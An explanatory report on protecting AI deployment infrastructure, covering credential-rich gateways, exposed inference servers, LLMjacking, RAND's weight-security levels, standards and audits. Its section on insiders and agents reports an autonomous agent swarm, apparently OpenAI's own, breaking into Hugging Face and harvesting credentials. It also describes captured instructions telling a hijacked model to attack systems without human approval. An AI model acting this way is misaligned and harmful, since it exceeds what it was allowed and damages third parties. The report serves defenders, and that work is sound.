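# Protecting AI deployment infrastructure from compromise: access controls, monitoring and incident information sharing

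## The parts of an AI deployment and who attacks them

AI deployment infrastructure is the set of machines, programs, credentials and stored models that an organisation uses to run AI in production, meaning for real users and with real data. Protecting it involves deciding how strong an attacker to plan for, closing services that strangers can reach, controlling who may do what, watching for intruders, and telling others when one gets in. Most of this is ordinary computer security. AI systems add problems chiefly because they concentrate in a few places things that thieves can use or sell: fast processors, paid access to models, company documents and sometimes a costly model that nobody else has.

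### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks the firm's assistant whether a policy covers storm damage. The handler types the question into an application, which holds the login session, the conversation so far and the standing instructions that the company places before every question. The application also holds a secret, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a person or program. It presents this secret to the next service.

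Before the question goes to a model, the application usually searches a retrieval database for relevant passages, here policy wordings and past claims, and attaches them. The database therefore contains copies of the firm's documents, sometimes gathered from systems that used to have separate permissions. The retrieval software may also hold secrets. In an account of three intrusions into AI systems, Microsoft (2026) explained that RAGFlow, an open-source retrieval platform, stores each customer's model settings and handles the provider keys that go with them.

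The question and its attachments then go to an AI gateway, a service between applications and models that routes requests and holds the keys for the models. LiteLLM is a common one. According to Microsoft, a LiteLLM gateway may hold or fetch the model providers' keys, a master key for administering the gateway, the connection details of its database, the routing rules, and records of virtual keys. The gateway issues each virtual key to a single team or application, with its own limits, so that the team never handles the provider's key.

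If the insurer runs its own model, the gateway passes the request to an inference server, the program that loads the model weights and returns the model's outputs. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and together with the model's code they are enough to run the model. The inference server needs a credential to read them from the weight store, which may be a disk or a cloud storage account. The model runs on accelerators, which are processors such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do many calculations at once. While it runs, their memory contains both the weights and the text of the current requests.

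An attacker can usually reach other credentials as well. In *Breached in 86 seconds* (2026), Microsoft security researchers Avi Sharma and Diwas Sedai examined inference servers running in pods, the small units in which the cluster software Kubernetes starts programs. They report that one compromised pod can expose three sets of credentials: those for other services inside the cluster, those for the build systems that deliver software and models to it, and those for the company's cloud account.

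As the answer travels back to the handler, the parts it passes through write logs. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from five countries advise operators to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. Such logs let a security team reconstruct an attack. The agencies also advise encrypting the logs along with the model weights, with good reason, since the logs hold a second copy of whatever customers typed.

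Several parts of the system are not on this path. An orchestration layer such as Kubernetes starts, places and connects the workloads on a cluster of machines, so whoever controls it can usually reach everything that runs there. Workflow engines such as Kestra run scheduled jobs and often have access to the secrets those jobs need. In one intrusion Microsoft investigated, Kestra could reach the control channel of the container software on its machine, and the attackers used this to read the settings of neighbouring containers, which often include cloud keys and database passwords.

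Data-processing workers convert uploaded files and datasets into a form the system can use. They open material from strangers, and one of them was the entry point for the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and datasets. Administrators' accounts can change any of these parts, and outside cloud providers own many of the machines. Anyone with an administrator's login to a cloud console can start new processors or turn on a paid model service in minutes.

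### Some basic security concepts

Security specialists classify harm to a system by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something. A thief who copies a company's private model breaches it. Integrity means that nobody has altered something without permission. In an example from Sharma and Sedai, an attacker modifies a model file on its way to the cluster and uploads it under its old label, signed with a legitimate credential, and the delivery system installs it. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. An attacker who exhausts a company's paid quota with a model provider damages availability, even without reading or changing anything.

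Access to each part depends on authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorisation, which establishes what that person or program may do. Either can fail on its own. A flaw in Kestra let an attacker with network access skip the login, which is a failure of authentication. A flaw in the LiteLLM gateway (CVE-2026-40217) let an attacker who already had an ordinary key turn it into an administrator's key, which is a failure of authorisation. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes the LiteLLM case, drawing on findings from the Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

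Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage from a stolen credential, because the thief can access only what its owner could. Practice falls well short of this rule. Workload identities are credentials issued automatically to programs to prove which one is making a request. Sharma and Sedai found that 51 per cent of those they observed in production were entirely inactive. An intruder could have used these identities, even though no one needed them.

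### Three kinds of operator

What a company has to protect depends on whose model it runs and where.

A laboratory that serves its own secret model has the most to lose. According to RAND (2024), a US research organisation, the weights matter more than any other single item. They are the product of all the money spent on training, which published estimates put at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's design, which their structure may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. He can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The laboratory's methods also need protection, and they are harder to secure. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that some of it can leak through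 a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

A company that hosts an open-weight model does not have to keep the weights secret, because the developer has already published them. RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a public model. But the company still needs to be sure that its copy is genuine, and it has to protect its accelerators, customers' prompts, documents and credentials. If it has trained the model further on private data, the resulting weights are confidential too. The NSA and its partners wrote their guidance mainly for operators of this kind, who run systems that another organisation developed.

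A company that calls other firms' models through a gateway holds no model weights. Its main assets are the providers' keys, the budget they draw on, and the text that passes through the gateway. The NSA guidance explicitly excludes organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. This is unfortunate, because the gateway cases of 2026 show how much such a company can lose.

The table shows who usually has charge of each part.

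| Part | Laboratory with its own secret model | Company hosting an open-weight model | Company calling outside models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application, retrieval database, data-processing workers | Laboratory for its own products, customers for theirs | Company | Company |
| AI gateway | Laboratory | Company | Company |
| Inference server and weight store | Laboratory | Company | Model provider |
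| Accelerators | Laboratory or its cloud provider | Company or its cloud provider | Model provider |
| Orchestration layer | Laboratory | Company | Company for its gateway and applications, model provider for the model |
| Logs | Laboratory | Company | Each for its own |
| Administrators' accounts and keys | Laboratory | Company | Company, including its accounts with the provider |

Contracts can change who is responsible for what. Usually a cloud provider is responsible for the buildings, the hardware and keeping customers separated from one another, and the customer for what it installs and its own keys and permissions. Many companies also belong in two columns, such as a hospital group that hosts an open model for patient records and calls a commercial one for everything else.

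### What the attackers want

The simplest aim is free computing power. The intruders in Microsoft's LiteLLM and Kestra cases both installed software that mines cryptocurrency, as intruders have done on ordinary servers for years. Others want the accelerators for AI work. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an article on a report by Google's threat analysts, describes an attacker who had an exposed access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site, and started powerful GPU machines at a victim's expense in April 2026. The same analysts suspect a China-linked espionage group, which they track as UNC6508, of running open-weight models inside its victims' cloud accounts. The group would gain privacy as much as money, because no model provider can see the prompts.

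Reselling stolen access to AI models has become a business in its own right. In what security researchers call LLMjacking, an attacker obtains a key or finds an unprotected model server, then sells the use of it. Google's analysts found one group breaking in and another selling the access. A service named Jet Night offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google infers from the price gap that the service can only be profitable if it uses stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly a million dollars, a much faster loss than cryptocurrency mining causes.

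The trade also uses servers that their owners left open. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that the firm Pillar Security used decoy systems to record 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar traced much of the activity to three linked operations. One scanned for open AI services, one tested them, and the third, a marketplace, resold the access at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price. Decoys record attempts, so these counts are weak evidence of how many real companies lost money. Mandiant's casework does show real losses, in finance, retail, technology and transport. In several of those cases, the victim had kept its cloud provider's AI services switched off and intruders turned them on with stolen keys, so a company can receive a large AI bill without having deployed any AI.

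Intruders may set out to steal customer data or find it while pursuing something else. In one of Mandiant's cases, an attacker searched data warehouse tables for database credentials, administrators' passwords and sensitive columns. A connected model gives an intruder access to more data, since the text sent to it may include customer records and source code. Many companies now also run servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and an exposed server can give an attacker direct access to file systems and databases.

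Model weights attract both spies and extortionists. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the leading models of its day leaked irretrievably, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Smaller owners are now targets too. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant worked on several extortion cases in which attackers took private models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies. One healthcare firm lost drug research and a model to a group that threatened to publish both. Attackers have a similar interest in government and military users of AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Attackers can also imitate a model without breaking in, by sending it questions and training another model on the replies. Google has seen extraction campaigns against its own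 models that ran to more than 100 million prompts, as reported in Techzine's *Google*.

Tampering is the aim that people worry about most, but the known cases illustrate it least well. People fear that attackers will alter a model to give wrong or harmful answers, whereas intruders have mostly altered the software around the model in order to steal. In the RAGFlow case, they added code that copied each new provider key as an administrator entered it. In March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM itself, and so reached the gateway's users through its supplier.

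Attackers can sabotage an AI deployment by running up its bill. The security company CrowdStrike calls this Cost Harvesting when attackers deliberately generate AI usage to hurt the victim financially. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that it was the most common damaging technique of its kind that the company saw over the past year. That ranking needs some care, because attackers who resell access also produce a huge bill, and the bill alone does not reveal the motive. In CrowdStrike's case study, nearly 200,000 requests arrived in two minutes, and many looked like the traffic of paying customers.

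### Insiders and AI agents

An insider may have any of these aims. Insiders pass authentication legitimately, and often authorisation too, so defending against them depends mostly on least privilege and close attention to unusual behaviour. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages on the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, as The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reported. The documents were about infrastructure and contained no weights, which supports RAND's point that a laboratory's secrets include more than its model files. In a case that is still unproven, US prosecutors have since charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive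 conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a long series of actions, are the newest kind of intruder. In the summer of 2026, a decoy run by the security company Symantec received the full instructions for one. They directed whatever model answered to scan for targets, break into common web software, steal credentials and install miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the operators looked for other people's unprotected models to do this planning, so that the models' owners paid for attacks on third parties. The decoy did not run the instructions, so the capture is evidence of what the operators intended, not of how well the agent works.

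The intrusion at Hugging Face is better evidence. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole campaign to an autonomous agent system, which harvested cloud and cluster credentials and then moved from the first machine into several internal clusters. Hugging Face did not know at the time whose system it was. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that a swarm of OpenAI's own agents had likely carried out the attack. So defenders may now face intrusions that no criminal launched. Google's analysts said in September that they had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, but their report covered April to June, before the Hugging Face intrusion in July.

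### How far this differs from ordinary server security

Weight files are very valuable and, for frontier models, run to terabytes, according to RAND. Their size helps defenders because a copy takes longer to move and is easier to notice. But customers expect to use the model at any hour, so a laboratory cannot simply keep the weights on a disconnected machine. RAND's security levels, from SL1 to SL5, grade protection for weights by the strength of attacker it should stop.

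Storing many credentials in one place is a more common problem, since it also affects companies that own no model weights. A gateway may hold a company's keys to every model provider it pays, while an ordinary web server usually holds the password to its own database. Microsoft recommends treating gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", a label administrators reserve for systems whose compromise can lead to the compromise of everything else.

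The serving software is new, and some of it is easy to install insecurely. The attackers Pillar Security described looked for machines running Ollama, a popular program for running open models, that answered anyone without a password. Attempts began within hours of a server appearing in public scan results. Teams are also used to inference servers downloading and installing packages while running, which would cause alarm elsewhere, so a malicious package is hard to notice. In the incident that gave Sharma and Sedai's paper its title, stolen credentials were sent out 86 seconds after such a package arrived.

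Machines with accelerators often run AI programs with high privileges, which Sharma and Sedai regard as a design requirement rather than a configuration mistake. An intruder who takes over one of these programs can often take over the whole machine without another exploit. Because accelerators are so expensive to rent, an hour's delay in noticing the intrusion costs far more than it would on a web server.

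Most intruders still get in the usual way. Mandiant found that LLMjacking cases most often began with a stolen cloud credential, and one group collected keys that developers had left in public code on GitHub. Symantec's researchers found that the agent they caught combined known techniques in a new way. The NSA and its partners likewise hold that the security requirements of ordinary IT apply to AI systems, and that the person accountable for an organisation's cybersecurity should also be accountable for its AI systems.

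## Setting the level of protection and checking that it is met

An operator cannot protect everything against every attacker, so it starts with a threat model, a written account of what it needs to protect, who might attack and how they would get in. The security team then names the strongest attacker it intends to stop, chooses controls that would stop that attacker, and records what remains exposed, and a senior manager accepts the remaining risk in writing. Without these records, nobody can tell after an intrusion whether a control failed or the organisation had knowingly left the gap.

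### A hospital with an open-weight model

Suppose a hospital group runs an open-weight model on its own accelerators to summarise patient records for doctors. The weights are public, so the group's list of assets to protect begins with the patient records in the retrieval database and the prompts and logs that repeat parts of them. The list also includes the accelerators, the credentials that connect the model to the records system, and the model file, since an altered model could produce wrong summaries. If the group has trained the model further on patient notes, it adds the resulting weights, because models can reproduce passages from their training data.

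Criminals who steal records and threaten to publish them, as in Mandiant's healthcare case, are probably the strongest attackers the hospital can afford to plan for. Curious employees are less skilled, but they start with a valid login. A foreign intelligence service might well get in, and the hospital may decide it can't afford to stop one.

The hospital chooses controls to block the routes these people would take. Extortion groups often start with a stolen password or an unpatched server, so the hospital gives administrators hardware security keys, keeps the inference server off the public internet and installs security updates quickly. To stop employees reading records through the assistant that they couldn't otherwise open, the retrieval database applies the permissions of the records system, so a doctor's question returns only passages the doctor could already open. Staff compare the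 model file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. They also practise working without the assistant in case an attacker disables it.

The hospital might record several remaining risks: it does not defend against intelligence services, it depends on the security of its records-system supplier, and an administrator with full rights could copy the database slowly without anyone noticing. If managers find the last risk too serious to accept, the team adds a control, such as requiring a second person to approve large exports, and revises the record.

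### Guidance and standards for ordinary operators

The hospital can take most of its controls from *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the April 2024 guidance from the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their partners. Under this guidance, the operator first secures the environment by settling who is responsible for what, obtaining a threat model from the system's developer, and hardening the machines and networks. It then protects the AI system by checking that model files are genuine, testing the model before use and after changes, securing its interfaces and restricting access to the weights. Once the system is running, the operator controls and logs access, trains staff, installs patches, plans for outages and has outsiders carry out audits and penetration tests.

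A hospital that downloads an open-weight model usually has no contract under which it can demand a threat model, so it has to write its own. The agencies also do not specify how their advice should vary with the type of attacker, so the hospital has to decide how far to take each item.

Standards bodies are turning advice of this kind into requirements that an auditor can check, and ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, has got furthest. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes the first version of its specification, which had 13 principles divided into 72 trackable items, covering a system from design to retirement. ETSI released an updated version as a formal European Standard in December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on guidelines from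 the British and American cyber agencies and on a UK government code of practice.

The American successors are still drafts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, which was open for comment until 30 January 2026, covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in defence, and attackers who use AI. After three online working sessions in April and May, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a presidential order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

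NIST's other project uses overlays to adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to AI. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* proposes five, covering generative models such as chat assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In October 2026, the newest document it listed was a January outline of the overlay for predictive models, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of readmission. That outline does not fit the hospital's language model, so the ETSI standard and the 2024 guidance are more useful to the hospital for now.

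### RAND's five security levels

General frameworks increasingly let each organisation set its own target. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND accepted that this is reasonable for a company that risks only its own money. But if a stolen model could endanger the public, outsiders need to know what a company means by "secure" weights. RAND's five levels are meant to give the word a common meaning.

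The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 methods of stealing weights, ranging from unpatched software and leaked passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts then helped score how feasible each method was for each of five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND generally assigned each method's control to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for state attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals need not defend against them.

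The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Examples of testing it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, least privilege, access logs, regular updates | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, monitoring of every copy | External reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |
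| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Central weight storage, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence | Continuous penetration testing, well-funded outside teams with access to design and code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware caps on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers | Attempts to remove the weights, physical break-in exercises |
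| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers | Active search for flaws nobody has yet reported |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, and the experts largely agreed on them. Moving from SL1 to SL2 requires more thoroughness, because a single forgotten copy or weak account can defeat the other protections. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counted them among the biggest risks at that level.

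At SL3 the defender must assume that an attacker already has some access, either as an employee or through a flaw that nobody else knows about. RAND's main remedy is to reduce the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At SL4 the defender also stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points and enforces the limits with specialized equipment. SL4 also requires confidential computing, which runs the model in hardware-protected memory designed to keep the machine's operator from reading it. At SL5 security takes priority over keeping the service running. For example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix an urgent fault.

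These definitions describe likelihoods. RAND's scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises with repeated attempts, and the attackers in its fourth class can mount more than 100 operations a year. The researchers also thought their estimates might be too low, because most state operations never become public. Their experts disagreed more about these attackers than about criminals, so the SL4 and SL5 lists are less well supported than those for lower levels.

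RAND described the lists as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard. Others have since begun to write standards based on them. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on AI data centre security includes a RAND talk on an SL3 standard and a talk on an SL5 "overlay" from the SL5 Task Force, a group of laboratories, data centre operators, chip suppliers and security specialists. SL4 has advanced mainly through the work on SL5, because an SL5 design has to include the SL4 controls.

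### A laboratory with a secret model

A laboratory that serves its own frontier model can use this scale directly. Its first task is to find all the weights, including backups and earlier versions, in each of the five settings RAND considered: training, research, internal use, service to customers, and installation on another organisation's premises. The laboratory also lists its training methods. In its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, RAND identified 44 ways of stealing such methods and proposed a separate set of five levels for them, so a laboratory can protect its weights to one level and its methods to another.

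Since a rival state could gain a great deal from the model, the laboratory decides it must stop intelligence agencies and adopts SL4 as its target. It cannot reach that level quickly. RAND generally recommends completing one level before spending heavily on the next, except on measures that take years. The laboratory might therefore bring its present systems up to SL3 while it orders hardware and designs buildings for SL4. Until it finishes, it has to record as a remaining risk that an intelligence agency could probably steal the weights.

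The team then considers each method of theft in turn. An engineer who takes a bribe may have every permission needed to read the weights, so the laboratory gives engineers an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it, and requires a colleague's approval for exceptions. An unknown software flaw could defeat any single barrier, so the laboratory uses independent layers that an attacker would need several flaws to get through. The laboratory also needs an inventory of the copies of the weights, and central storage for them, so that no backup is forgotten. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, better encryption does not stop an engineer who is allowed to decrypt the weights.

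Even at SL4, the laboratory would remain vulnerable to a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Its own government may also be a risk. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to secure than its analysis implies for companies in countries whose intelligence services act against domestic organisations.

### The dispute over SL5

In 2024 RAND concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community. A commercial model has to be connected to the internet, and off-the-shelf products could not defend a connected system against a determined and capable state. Past breaches support this view, since intruders have got into US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft despite their heavy investment in security. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so another attack costs them much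 less than it would cost a criminal group starting from nothing.

Commercial pressure makes the problem harder. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless a laboratory cut the number of people with access to a few dozen at most, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought this would be a very effective barrier with little effect on customers, while others expected it to fail and damage the service. A few experts thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, and a few believed SL3 would already stop everyone.

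The case for SL5 has become stronger since then. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings for running finished models and says they "can be built today with proven technologies". The design strictly separates the parts of the system, connects them through data diodes (hardware that lets data travel in only one direction) and uses mathematical proofs to check important components. The size of the weights also makes them easier to protect. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 specialists in cyber and hardware security, points out that nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes or pass it on in conversation.

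The two RAND reports conflict less than their wording suggests. The earlier one considered everything a laboratory does with its weights, while the later one covers only a purpose-built centre that answers questions with a trained model. The flow of questions into such a centre and answers out of it is narrow and predictable. Researchers who train and alter models need much wider access, and the centre's weights have to come from their systems. RAND also recommends the new centres for national security and emergency response, where customers may accept costs that an ordinary chatbot business would not.

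Time is the other point of disagreement. In a talk titled *Security* (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that the group wanted to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. Having the option means having the buildings, equipment and staff ready before anyone decides that a model needs them. The task force had grown from around 40 people to more than 50 by the time the Institute for Security and Technology published *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The evidence so far makes SL5 plausible for serving a finished model, but it does not show that an entire laboratory could work at that level and keep releasing models at its present pace.

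Technical security standards for AI data centres are also at an early stage. IAPS found none written specifically for these facilities and recommended developing one in phases, starting with current best practice. In July 2026 NIST published a first draft on the subject, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal alert, describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. A laboratory could use such a document to look for weaknesses, but would struggle to use it to demonstrate SL4 or SL5.

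### What developers have promised

Several laboratories have published policies that require stronger protection for a model as its capabilities become more dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, were early examples. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies often defined the required security by the attackers a model should withstand, but did not yet contain concrete plans for achieving it. The policies are also voluntary, and developers can rewrite them. Anyone relying on one should check which attackers the current version excludes, especially insiders and states, and what the developer commits to do if it misses its own standard.

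On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary accord with President Trump, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. The controls concern dangerous capabilities and models that break into other systems. None of these four measures specifically covers theft of model weights, so a company could follow the accord and still protect its weights poorly.

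Illinois has gone further on this point. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, from January 2028 large developers must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, including by their own staff. The duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so the hospital is well outside it. Each developer sets its own level of protection, but from 2027 it may not make materially false statements about whether it complies with its framework.

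### Tests, certificates and audits

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission and under agreed rules. For the hospital, they might spend two weeks looking for a way from the public website to the patient records, then repeat the exercise with an ordinary employee's login. A successful break-in shows that the hospital has a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers did not find one in the time they had. The agreed rules also limit what the test can show, because testers who may not contact staff cannot find out whether an employee would give a password to a stranger.

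The testers should resemble the attacker in the threat model. From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for red teams, which imitate a particular attacker over a longer period and have generous funding and access to the design and code. They also test what an insider could do. At SL4 they need experience with intelligence agencies, and they try to get the weights out of the building or network. A laboratory can use a dummy file the same size as the weights, so that a successful test does not create a real leak.

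An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an accredited body found a working system for managing information security, within a scope that the company chose. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often several months. Both certificates and reports are useful to a hospital choosing a cloud provider, because providers rarely let each customer run its own tests. But the scope may leave out the service the hospital wants to buy, so the hospital should read the system description and the exceptions as well as the conclusion.

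Neither document specifies which attackers the company can stop. RAND includes established government standards in its levels, such as the US government's strictest general requirements for cloud services at SL4, but only as one item in a much longer list. Even demanding regulation can fail to stop state attackers. US intelligence assessments cited by RAND found that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) likewise treats data centres for frontier models as a separate class, because they hold a lot of value in one place and face threats from both states and sophisticated insiders.

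An audit compares what an organisation does with what it has promised or what a rule requires. The White House accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits its signatories to outside assessments of whether their controls "are operating as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. One company could hire a red team for six months, another could commission a document review, and both could say they had met the commitment. The accord also creates no legal duty, so its effect depends heavily on what the companies publish about the results.

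From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification, since earlier laws in California, New York and Europe relied mostly on developers' own reports. According to The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the public will see redacted summaries, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

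Auditors will mainly judge a developer against its own framework. A developer that promises SL2 and achieves it may pass, while one that promises SL4 and falls slightly short may fail, even though its weights are much safer. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a related objection from TechNet, a technology industry group, that private firms would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting companies could do the work. He may be right about access logs and approval procedures, which accountants already examine for other clients. But testing a developer's claim that it can keep out an intelligence agency requires people who have faced one, and what they have to check will depend largely on the final wording of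 the NIST and SL5 drafts.

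## Closing network exposure and patching the serving software

The hospital group in the earlier example planned to keep its inference server off the public internet and to install security updates quickly. Both require knowing which servers it has, and AI teams often set up their own, so the work starts with an inventory. The operator then removes management interfaces from the internet, requires a login where the software has none, separates its networks, limits outbound connections to named destinations, and installs patches. Patching comes last because the earlier steps also protect against flaws that nobody has fixed yet, but the operator should patch a public server with a known critical flaw without waiting to finish the other steps.

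### Finding everything that is running

The inventory should cover inference servers, gateways, workflow tools and notebooks, which are documents that let data scientists run code from a web browser. Companies frequently deploy such tools outside their normal security review, and vulnerability scanners often miss them until well after a flaw becomes public, according to *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), an account of an attack on a model server by the cloud security company Sysdig. The security team can find many of these tools by looking for GPU machines on the cloud bill, scanning the company's addresses from inside and outside its network, and searching build files for the names of AI packages. For each tool, the team records the owner, the version, the addresses where the tool accepts connections and the credentials the tool can access.

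Ollama, a program for running open models, by default answers only programs on the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. A core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity, while more than a third of the servers appeared only once. A company that scans its own addresses once a year could therefore easily miss a server that a developer opens for a week. Nearly half of the servers advertised that their models could call outside tools, which may give a stranger access to those tools as well as the model.

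In May 2026 the security firm Cyera gave a later, higher estimate of roughly 300,000 exposed Ollama servers, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). Neither figure is a count of exposed companies. More than half of the servers SentinelLABS found were on telecom networks of the kind that serve homes, and many probably belong to hobbyists.

Installing one package can also install AI software that it depends on. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, that depend on the LiteLLM gateway. A company can therefore run LiteLLM even if no one there chose it, so the inventory needs to list these indirect dependencies too.

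### Management interfaces and missing logins

Administrators use a management interface to start jobs, load models or change settings. Customers never need it, so the operator can take it off the internet without affecting them. This usually means changing the address the program listens on, adding a firewall rule and having administrators connect through a private network or a proxy that verifies their identity. Someone should then try to reach the interface from outside the network, because a forgotten cloud rule can leave it open.

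Ray, a framework that spreads AI work across many machines, is a well-known example of the danger of network exposure. Its job interface accepts code over the network and runs it, and for years it had no login, so anyone who could reach an exposed cluster could run programs on it. In a campaign known as ShadowRay, attackers used such clusters to mine cryptocurrency. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that the missing login was a vulnerability because users were supposed to run Ray inside a trusted network. Operators therefore could not rely on a patch to protect them.

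Other serving software has similar defaults. Sysdig found that several administrative functions of LMDeploy, an open-source program for serving language and vision models, required no login by default. One of them could disconnect parts of a cluster from each other. The inference server vLLM is more popular, with over three million downloads a month according to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* (2026), and it also accepts requests from anyone until the operator sets a key.

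Setting the key may not be enough. A critical flaw in vLLM, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-22778, also affected servers with a key because one route processed requests before checking it, according to *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) in OSV's public database of open-source flaws. It is safer to put a separate proxy in front of the server to check every request and refuse any route that customers don't need. The operator can then test each remaining route by sending requests without credentials.

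### Flaws that a login does not fix

Requiring a login keeps strangers out, but a customer or anyone with a stolen customer key can still send harmful data. An application may also pass on a harmful file or link from someone else. Inference servers are particularly exposed to harmful input because they accept many kinds of data and move it between many programs.

One common fault is loading untrusted data unsafely. Python's pickle format stores program objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads it. Pickle is convenient for passing data between trusted programs, but loading it from an open network connection is dangerous. In 2024 Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack loaded pickle data from unauthenticated connections made with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. The company then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang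 and Modular's Max Server, and named this group of flaws ShadowMQ.

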